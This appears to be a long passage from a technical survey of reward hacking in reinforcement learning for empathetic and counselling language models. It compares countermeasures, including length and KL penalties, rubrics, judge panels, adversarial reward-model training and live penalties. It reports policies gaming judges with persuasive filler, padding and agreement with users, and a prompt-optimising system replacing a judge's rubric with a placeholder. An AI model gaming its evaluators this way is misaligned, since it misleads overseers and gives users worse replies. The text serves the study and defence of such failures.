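Judges that compare two responses are especially prone to lucky guesses because there are only two possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) checked judges' written critiques against human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from one 7-billion-parameter judge. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare in maths, since a wrong method seldom produces the right number. In one example, a judge compared two messages to a friend who had lost a job. It praised the "upbeat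 energy" of one, while the human critic objected that the message minimised the friend's pain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues gave judges a bonus when their verdict was right and their critique made the same main points as the human one. This trained more accurate judges than rewarding the verdict alone. But basing the bonus on the share of the human's points that the judge covered tended to lead to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can cover more of them by criticising everything. The researchers therefore used a measure that also penalises irrelevant criticisms.

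### Rewarding the analysis and penalising repetition

*COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a reward for reasoning directly to a model that gives emotional support. Before each reply, the model works out what the person's problem is, what they feel, and which kind of support suits them. A reward model adds or subtracts one point for each of these three steps, one for whether the reply is at least as good as a reference, and one for whether every required part is present.

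If these points are added together, the analysis counts for more than the reply. A policy with three correct steps and a poor reply gets 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, while one with three wrong steps and a good reply gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. A developer may want good analysis, but the user sees only the reply. Even the best version of the reward model caught only 36% of the wrong analyses of feelings and 45% of the wrong choices of strategy. GPT-4o caught 4% and 11%.

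Later in training, the policy's replies became repetitive. To counter this, the researchers divided the reward by two measures of similarity:

new reward = reward / ((1 + τ × similarity to the other sampled replies) × (1 + τ × similarity to the conversation so far))

The factor τ is close to 0 for very short replies, to avoid penalizing a plain "hello", and close to 1 for longer ones. Suppose two replies each earn 3 points and τ is 1. A repetitive reply with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 keeps 3 / (1.8 × 1.5) ≈ 1.1 points. A less repetitive one with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 keeps about 1.9.

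The formula has the opposite effect on bad replies, because rewards in this system can be negative. If both replies had earned −3, the repetitive one would end up with −1.1 and the fresh one with −1.9, so training would favor the repetitive one. The formula also compares a reply only with others in the same conversation, so it would not detect an opening like "Okay" that the policy used once with each of hundreds of people.

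The table shows results for four versions of the model, all on scales up to 100. The last column gives a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation.

| Training | Variety of expression | Average over seven qualities | Final mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0 | 77.4 | 19.1 |
| RL, separate reward models for analysis and reply | 63.1 | 77.7 | 29.9 |
| RL, one reward model for both | 64.9 | 79.7 | 36.2 |
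| RL, one reward model and repetition control | 76.9 | 82.4 | 48.9 |

RL without repetition control made the replies less varied, and the last version restored the variety. It is unclear how much the formula contributed to this recovery, because the researchers also credit separately rewriting training dialogues in the style of different personalities. GPT-4o simulated the user, gave half of the grades in the middle columns and wrote some of the training replies, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

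### Length penalties

The simplest way to stop padding is to subtract points for it. In emotion recognition, where a model had learned to list ever more near-synonyms, *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) gives this formula for answers with too many words:

penalty factor = 1 / (words in the answer − correct labels + 1)

With two correct labels, a four-word answer keeps a third of its reward. This penalty works because the correct number of words is known, but nobody knows the correct length of a reply to the exhausted user. If the penalty is too weak, padding still raises the reward, and if it is too strong, the policy learns to be curt.

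Even a perfectly calibrated penalty cancels the reward for only one cue. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 50 words and 1.5 points for agreeing that the user's sister is selfish. If the developer subtracts one point for every 50 words, a response still gains 1.5 points for agreeing.

| Reply | Quality | Words | Score | Score after length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful suggestion | 2 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
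| Padded sympathy | 1 | 200 | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement about the sister | 1 | 50 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The length penalty shifts what training favors from padding to taking sides, which might do the user more harm. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), such a shift can happen when a reward model relies on several misleading features that tend to occur together and each give some indication of quality. The paper identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes when length is corrected. A developer who adds a length penalty should therefore measure whether the policy agrees with users more often, as well as whether its replies are shorter.

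### Limits on KL divergence

A KL penalty doesn't require the developer to know which cue the policy will exploit. For a single reply, it changes the reward to:

reward = score − β × log(new probability of the reply / original probability)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If training continued until this reward could rise no further, the odds of a reply over one scoring d points lower would be multiplied by e^(d/β). A one-point lead would multiply the odds by 2.7 with β at 1, and by about 22,000 with β at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 to train their empathy judge. With that coefficient, a lead of just one hundredth of a point would multiply the odds by 22,000, so the main limit on such a run is when training stops.

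The penalty is also small for some of the worst habits. Suppose the original policy opened 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the trained one always does. That opening makes each reply 100 times as likely as before, and log 100 is 4.6. Now suppose the policy has learned to write a much better reply of 100 tokens, each twice as likely as before. The logarithm is then 100 × log 2, or 69. At any β, the penalty for the better reply is 15 times the penalty for the stock opening.

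A KL penalty stopped the refusals that Miao and colleagues saw in response to questions about chinchillas and deer, so it can help when the exploit requires text very different from what the starting model writes. Baldo and colleagues also trained with a KL term, but the quality of their counselling model still fell. Their term may limit the size of each update rather than the total distance from the starting policy, so their result is not a clean test of the penalty above.

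### Rubrics

Other developers want to avoid preference reward models altogether, and use a judge's rubric score as the reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Scoring a reply by the weighted share of criteria it meets lets easy criteria make up for a missed one that matters more. Suppose a rubric for the exhausted user has ten easy criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as naming the tiredness or using a warm tone, and one criterion with a weight of 3, offering a practical way to get some sleep. A reply that meets only the easy criteria scores 10/13, or 0.77. The reply that suggests sharing out the nights scores 6/13, or 0.46, if it also meets three of the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes grouping criteria and giving the policy credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Like the product of reasoning and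 outcome, this stops success on one criterion from making up for failure on another.

The judge may also mark a criterion as met when it isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a policy on medical and science rubrics, classified 53,447 such errors. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply never stated. In 29%, the reply was on the right topic but did not make the required point. A weak judge made about seven times as many errors as a strong one, with nearly the same proportion of each type. Developers can therefore reduce these errors by using a better judge, and can also prevent some by splitting up criteria that have several parts.

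No judge can correct for what the rubric leaves out. On 78.4% of prompts in the medical run, judges working without the rubric preferred the original model even to the policy trained with the strong judge. That policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness on a seven-point scale.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is that people can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than every way an answer can mislead or bore. In their rubrics, 90% of the weight was on things a reply should contain, and under 9% was on correctness or on things it should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met slipped from 52% to 50%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they did not retrain with a different balance of weights.

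### Dropping criteria at random

Many criteria appear in rubric after rubric, so a model that learns to satisfy "well organised" with a bulleted summary can raise its score wherever that criterion is used. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. They score all replies to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

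On average, this hardly changes which replies win, but it does change how steadily they win. Suppose two replies each lead their group by 4 points, one on a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, the first lead vanishes half the time and the second only once in 16. Training should then reinforce broad improvements more consistently than tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

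They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows Claude's grades in percent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600, when exploitation was well under way.

| Policy and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
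|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the larger policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have produced a much better model than training with dropout to step 600. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few criteria were left to cover what makes an answer good.

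Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, and the second scored 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. The larger science policy's gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, and dropping each criterion independently at a rate of 50% removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. Grades improved by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain was for the medical policy whose repeated runs differed by 3.1 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. To test such remedies under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and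 colleagues plant known biases in a judge and record when the policy begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Can anyone write a rubric for empathy?

Medical and science answers contain facts that a rubric can list, but Baldo and colleagues argue that counselling depends on much that is hard to put into words, and a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They cite the study by Jafari and colleagues, in which psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another despite sharing a rubric and practising with it. The psychiatrists seem to have judged a reply's overall risk first rather than weighing each factor separately, so adding up scores for separate factors may not reflect how they decide.

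A study of simulated counselling in Japanese, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), found that single experts' ratings had similarly low reliability, between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales, including empathy. The experts complained of shallow emotional reflection. The judge models often gave credit for a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick planning in conversations with little emotional depth, so a policy trained on their scores could learn these traits without getting better at understanding people.

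Raters agree much more on some narrower questions. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained raters reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothes the person and 0.69 on whether it reframes the situation, compared with 0.40 on whether it endorses the person's account. Using the *VERA-MH* safety rubric, judge models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Written criteria therefore seem to suit behaviour that people can point to in the text and safety rules that a reply must not break.

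The criteria on which experts agree cover less than empathy, and some are easy to fake. The ornate reply to the exhausted user, for example, would probably meet one of them, "Soothes the person". It would be safer to treat such criteria as minimum requirements, so that a reply loses points for failing one but gains none for exceeding it.

Rubrics have an advantage where experts disagree on principle, as the psychiatrists did about reminding users that a reply came from an AI. To write a rubric, the developer has to decide whether replies should include the reminder, rather than average the experts' ratings, and anyone who reads the rubric can object to that decision.

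## Using several judges instead of one

Developers can also limit exploitation by having several judges score each reply. If one judge overrates ornate restatement and another doesn't, the habit should raise the combined score less than it raises the first judge's score. How much less depends on how the developer combines the scores.

Three rules are common. The *mean* gives every judge equal weight. The *minimum* keeps only the lowest score, so a reply does well only if every judge likes it. The third rule lowers the mean when the judges disagree:

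combined score = mean − λ × spread

The spread is the standard deviation or the variance of the judges' scores, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. The table applies the rules to invented scores out of 10, using the standard deviation and a λ of 1.

| Reply to the exhausted user | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate restatement | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 4.2 |
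| Suggestion to share out the nights | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Long sympathetic reply | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean still ranks the ornate restatement above the suggestion. The other two rules rank the suggestion higher because they give more weight to the third judge's low score for the restatement. None of the three rules penalizes the long sympathetic reply. All three judges favor such replies and give this one the same score, so the minimum equals the mean and the spread is zero.

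Cautious rules, such as taking the minimum score, can also punish good replies. If one judge mistakes frankness for coldness, a useful suggestion can get a low score even when the other judges rate it highly. A judge that grades everything two points lower than the others decides nearly every score under the minimum, but its harshness does not affect advantages based on the mean.

### How correlated errors limit a panel

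Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c. The error variance of their mean is:

(k × s² + k × (k − 1) × c × s²) / k² = s² × (c + (1 − c) / k)

Averaging four judges reduces the variance to a quarter of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of it if c, the correlation between their errors, is 0.6. Adding more judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance can never fall below 60% of a single judge's.

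| Number of judges | Variance left, c = 0 | Variance left, c = 0.39 | Variance left, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 54% | 70% |
| 9 | 11% | 46% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 39% | 60% |

The formula describes an average over ordinary replies, but training pushes a policy toward the replies that score highest. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the reward for an error that only one judge makes, but not for an error that they all make. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for reward models. Adding more reward models removes their independent errors, but if their average is biased, the trained policy converges to the one that the biased average favours.

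### Early experiments with reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used small open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

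With flipped labels and best-of-n sampling, averaging the five reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation. Using the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, did not, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. In RL, these two methods prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited quality. Adding a fifth reward model to the first four usually helped little.

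Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference labels. They pretrained a language model five times, each with a different seed and sample of text, and fine-tuned each version into five reward models. They also had to put the scores on a common scale, because Bradley-Terry fitting allows each reward model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant, which makes the minimum across models meaningless.

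The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 replies, they disagreed more than half the time. The researchers then tested groups of five models on summarisation, using a larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the original policy.

| Who chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
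| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the reward models separately probably helped because a reward model learns much of how it represents text during pretraining. Reward models that share the same pretraining tend to misjudge unfamiliar replies in the same way, even when they are fine-tuned differently.

Even the groups of separately pretrained reward models shared some biases. When an assistant was trained with RL to be helpful, the share of its answers containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Subtracting the spread in scores could not prevent this, because all five reward models extrapolated from their training data in the same direction and so gave similar scores to replies unlike any in that data.

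Coste and colleagues may have missed exploits of this kind because their gold standard was also a reward model and could have had the same biases as the judges.

### Judges from different companies

A developer can query models from several companies, which share neither weights nor pretraining runs, so one might expect their errors to be nearly independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

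The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such judges reduce the error variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones would. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

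All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. On a separate benchmark of preferences between replies, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. A developer needs trusted answers to identify the best judge. Even with such answers, statistical methods for weighting the votes recovered little of the loss.

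*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar result for small judges that checked answers against a known solution. The best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Debating one another made the judges less accurate in every configuration tested.

### Panels that grade empathy

Judges disagree much more about empathy than about whether a user is in crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model graded 3,000 replies from mental health, companion and coaching conversations. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.24 for empathy, the lowest of the six qualities graded, and about 0.80 for whether the user was in crisis.

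When judges agree little, averaging their scores can reduce the noise, but some of the disagreement here was systematic. When users were in crisis, Gemini marked 9.7% of the replies as failures and Claude marked 30.8%. Gemini's grades for crisis handling were also 1.89 points higher than a psychologist's on a five-point scale, and an equal-weight mean of three judges would still include a third of that excess. The comparison with the psychologist rests on 173 replies and one person, who had helped to design the rubric. The researchers were also releasing a judge of their own.

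Judges may also favour replies from their own model family. Gemini scored its own family's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, but much of that gap is general leniency, since it scored about 0.7 points higher across all replies. Claude scored its own family's replies only 0.12 points lower than the others did, compared with about 0.6 points lower overall, so it seems to have favoured them too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) corrects for such differences in leniency and finds favouritism in all four families it tested. A panel that includes a judge from the policy's own family therefore gives the policy an unfair advantage.

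To catch safety failures, a developer may want to flag a reply if any judge objects. If three judges each miss 20% of dangerous replies independently, the panel misses only 0.8%. But if each judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, the panel wrongly flags up to 15%. Correlated errors would reduce both the gain in detection and the increase in false alarms.

A panel of judges can still miss a whole category of behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used the majority vote of three judges to assess whether models gave in to simulated patients in emergency care. On 95 conversations, the panel agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about which models had given in. But one physician labelled 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 11%, while the panel never used that label.

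Chi and colleagues had better results with two judges from different model families. Both agreed substantially with the average of two clinically trained raters about whether a reply endorses the person's account (kappa 0.63 for Qwen and 0.65 for Claude). Those figures don't show whether the two judges made mistakes on the same replies, which determines how much a second judge adds.

A panel of three models would still have accepted many of the incoherent replies that fooled the judges of Zhang and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 12.5%, 28.1% and 32.3% of them, respectively. If the panel accepted a reply as human only when all three models did, it would have accepted about 43% of these replies if the models' errors were independent, and between 27% and 68% depending on how much the errors actually overlapped. These replies are a severe test, but they resemble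 what a policy produces after it has found a flaw in its judges.

### Training against the panel

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems without showing its evaluators the answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

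The researchers then averaged the reward over four evaluators from different families. Because the reward is a logarithm of a probability, averaging it is cautious: one low score pulls the result down sharply. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the result is equivalent to 0.29, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.68. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed just as before. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

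Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether errors that a model learns from one judge also fool other judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the same kind of maths problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the ones it accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, with no gain in accuracy. Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had not been used in the training.

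| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

Using the strict three-family panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

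Zhou also proves that no rule can solve the problem if a judge's approval never counts against an answer and every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Under those conditions, making wrong answers look more plausible can't lower the panel's acceptance rate. The proof doesn't cover subtracting the spread, because one judge's higher score can increase the disagreement and lower the total. But when all the judges give the same score, as with the three 9s for the long sympathetic reply, there is no spread to subtract.

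Changing how the judge reached its verdict worked. When the same Qwen model had to write down its own answer before assessing the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72%. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the problem has an answer that can be matched exactly.

Wang also trained two policies on maths using judges' verdicts, but found less transfer between judges. Errors learned against the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those learned against stronger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. A second judge may therefore catch errors that exploit a weak judge's peculiarities but miss those convincing enough to fool a strong one.

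Wang's main question was whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. If the lead mattered most, a judge further ahead of its policy should take longer to exploit. In one planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, but the 3-billion judge was exploited 3.5 times sooner.

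Across 12 pairings of a judge and a policy, judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less deeply by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one included a judge smaller than its policy. The results favour spending money on one stronger judge before adding several weak ones, though Wang did not test panels of judges.

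### From maths to empathy

Zhou and Wang worked mainly with school maths and small models, and Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a panel would accept a bad reply to the exhausted user. A supportive reply can be useful in one way and clumsy in another, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong like a maths answer.

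Zhou's results also depend on how often the policy is wrong. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. When the policy could reason in writing and got 84% right, the acceptance rate was only 9 points higher than the accuracy. A counselling model that already writes mostly good replies might also have less room to exploit its judges, but nobody has an answer key to measure this.

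The mechanism probably carries over to caring text. It requires only that judges respond to the same appearance of quality, and caring text often has that appearance. Keeman and Keeman suggest that models trained to please people may, as judges, mistake hollow validation for empathy. If so, models from different companies could share the bias because their developers rewarded similar behaviour.

Zhou's remedy is harder to apply here. A judge could first write down what the exhausted user most needs, perhaps relief from some of the nights, and then check whether the reply offers it. But good replies can meet different needs, so a reply that doesn't match the judge's answer isn't necessarily bad. Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work.

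### A panel for training or for evaluation

When a panel is used only for evaluation, no policy is trained to raise its scores, so independent errors partly cancel, as the formula predicts. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that rewrote prompts to raise a score. One system replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's grades became unreadable, the software recorded them all as 3, and the system kept the change because 3 happened to be closer to the human average.

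Evaluation also requires far fewer judgements than training. A panel of three judges would have had to make 307,200 judgements to grade the 102,400 replies in Sword Health's training run. The same panel would make 18,000, about 6% as many, to grade six checkpoints on 1,000 conversations each. A developer can therefore use stronger judges for evaluation.

Reward models take more computation to train the more the developer wants them to differ. Fine-tuning several copies of one model takes fairly little, but pretraining several models from scratch takes more than most developers have. Either way, every reward model has to score every reply during the language model's training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this extra memory and computation as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward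 model instead.

A developer with three good judges would usually do better to train on one and keep the other two for evaluation, because a panel that supplies the reward is no longer an independent check. The other two may still share the training judge's flaws, so people also need to read some of the replies. *JuryProbe* (2026), which concerns factual claims, sends a panel's riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence. For supportive replies, psychologists could do the checking, and they should read some replies that every judge rated highly as well as those that divided the panel, because a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring long expressions of sympathy, produces no disagreement.

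## Attacking the evaluator and repairing it during training

A developer can also search for an evaluator's flaws before the policy learns to exploit them. One kind of adversarial test looks for bad replies that the evaluator rates highly. Another tests the trained policy on difficult users, who reject its suggestions or demand that it take their side. Developers need both, because a policy can handle an angry user badly even if no one can find a flaw in its evaluator.

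### Searching for replies that the evaluator overrates

A developer can use hard negatives, like the incoherent replies that had fooled Zhang and colleagues' judges, to repair a reward model:

1. Search for bad replies that the reward model scores highly.
2. Pair each one with a good reply to the same prompt, and mark the good reply as preferred.
3. Add the pairs to the preference data and retrain the reward model.
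4. Search again with the retrained reward model, and stop when the search no longer succeeds.

Searching by hand would be slow, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do it. This attacking model learned through RL to write replies on which two reward models disagree. If the reward model under attack scored a reply above the average for its prompt, the attacking model received:

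attack reward = score from the attacked reward model − λ × score from another reward model

Any reply below that average received a lower reward than any reply above it. The researchers rescaled both reward models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

Suppose λ is 10. A reply that scores 1.5 with the attacked reward model and −1 with the other gives the attacking model a reward of 11.5. A reply that scores 1.5 with both gives it −13.5, so it learns to avoid such replies, whether they are good or both reward models overrate them. The search therefore misses any flaw that the two reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

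They kept only the replies that caused unusually strong disagreement, and paired each with a better-than-average reply from an ordinary model. Nobody had to label the pairs. In each round they added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the attacking model's reply while human annotators, or a large judge model, preferred an ordinary one.

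| Reward model | Successful attacks, human annotators | Successful attacks, Llama 3 405B | Example of what it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

The judge model identified far fewer of the bad replies used against the 70-billion-parameter reward model than people did. This is partly because the judge was credited only when it preferred the same reply after the two were shown in reverse order, but the researchers suspect that such replies also fool judge models.

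Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. Policies trained on a repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. But in a version of the experiment with a gold reward model, the policies' peak quality barely changed. The repair mostly delayed the decline, and the procedure took three times the computation of ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacking model's replies resemble one another.

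The attacks also help explain why subtracting the spread of several reward models' scores from the reward works poorly. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary replies (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacking model's replies (−0.70). Strong disagreement is a good way to find bad replies, but small disagreements mostly add noise to the reward.

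An attacking model can find flaws, such as gibberish and missing punctuation, that an ordinary policy would seldom reach. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal time, human annotators counted only 18% to 24% of its replies as successful attacks. Many of the others were good replies with quirks such as too much formatting. The flaws that matter in a counselling model, such as stock validation and stacked questions, are much subtler than the ones the attacking model finds.

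A repair may also protect against only one kind of bad reply. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of manipulation often gives little protection against others. Training against several kinds together worked better, and the resulting reward models reduced reward hacking in RL. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that retraining also taught judges to resist nearly empty answers.

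### Corrective pairs that failed

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair Sword Health's reward model in a similar way, but with replies from real training. They already had a list of 20 habits that the counselling model had picked up, and thousands of replies that a judge had checked for those habits. Each new pair contained two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply had none of the habits and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 samples.

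The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate on test data, compared with 78.5% before. When the researchers trained the counselling model on it, MindEval grades again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

In another training run with the retrained reward model, a language model monitoring the run listed 15 exploits. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the original ones, and some clearly are. The counselling model now sometimes ended a conversation with a single word such as "Night.", or asked how an exercise had felt before the person had tried it. But at least six of the 15 closely match exploits on the original list: two involve stacked questions, two involve restatement, and the other two involve ready-made answers and unrequested explanations. The retrained reward model may therefore still have rewarded some habits that the new pairs were meant to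 discourage.

The one-word replies could be an overcorrection. Most of the original habits make replies longer, so a reward model can rank many of the new pairs correctly by preferring the shorter reply. That rule would work until a policy learned to write replies that were too short.

The researchers chose preferred replies that the original reward model had scored highly, which may have caused another problem. If that model overrated some habit missing from the list, the new pairs probably taught the retrained model to overrate it too. Having a psychologist choose the preferred replies might have avoided this, but would have required a lot of reading for 15,000 pairs.

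The result is consistent with that of Bukharin and colleagues, whose repaired reward models also only delayed the decline in most respects. Bukharin and colleagues went through the cycle of attack and repair twice and taught the reward model to reject obviously bad text. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and the replies they taught the reward model to reject contained habits that are often harmless in a single reply. More rounds might have helped, but each would have required a new reward model and a new training run.

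### Penalties written while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues therefore prefer to leave the reward model unchanged and correct the reward as the policy changes. In their method, Dynalize, a language model periodically reads the policy's replies and writes penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seems to score highly.

Every five training steps, the language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and labels marking those that scored above the average for their prompt. It looks for flaws in the above-average replies, since training already discourages the others. It can then describe a new flaw in one or two sentences, precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply, or return an empty list. After another check for overlap with existing penalties, at most one new penalty takes effect.

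A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every training reply against all the active penalties. The reward is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty ends once no sampled reply triggers it. GLM 5.2 reads in the background, so the policy can keep training.

One published example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A person says they still talk to an old friend now and then, but the conversations aren't the same. The policy trained on the reward model alone answers in about 150 words. It opens with "Okay", restates the person's loss at length, announces what the conversation should look at next, and tells the person what their real question is. Four of the 20 penalties seem to cover these habits. The policy trained with Dynalize agrees that the person can't go back to who they and their friend were, and asks what they miss most in those conversations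 now.

Baldo and colleagues do not publish the scores of these replies. Suppose the long reply scores 1.6 and the short one 0.9, all four penalties are active, and the group contains only these two replies.

| Reply | Score | Penalties | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long analysis | 1.6 | 4 | −0.4 | +0.35 | −0.65 |
| Short question | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.35 | +0.65 |

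Training makes the long analysis more likely when there are no penalties, and the short question more likely when there are. The penalty has to be large enough, because a habit that raises the reward model's score by 0.6 would still add 0.1 to the total after a penalty of 0.5.

Penalties also need to start before a habit has spread to every reply, because subtracting 0.5 from every reply's score in a group doesn't change their advantages. Assuming that replies are independent, when 60% of them open with "Okay", a group of 16 almost always includes some that don't. When 99% do, every reply in 85% of groups opens that way, and the penalty has no effect on those groups. In the actual run, "Okay" spread as it had without Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered it.

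### How much the penalties helped

The policies trained with Dynalize got better benchmark scores than those trained on the reward model alone, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training.

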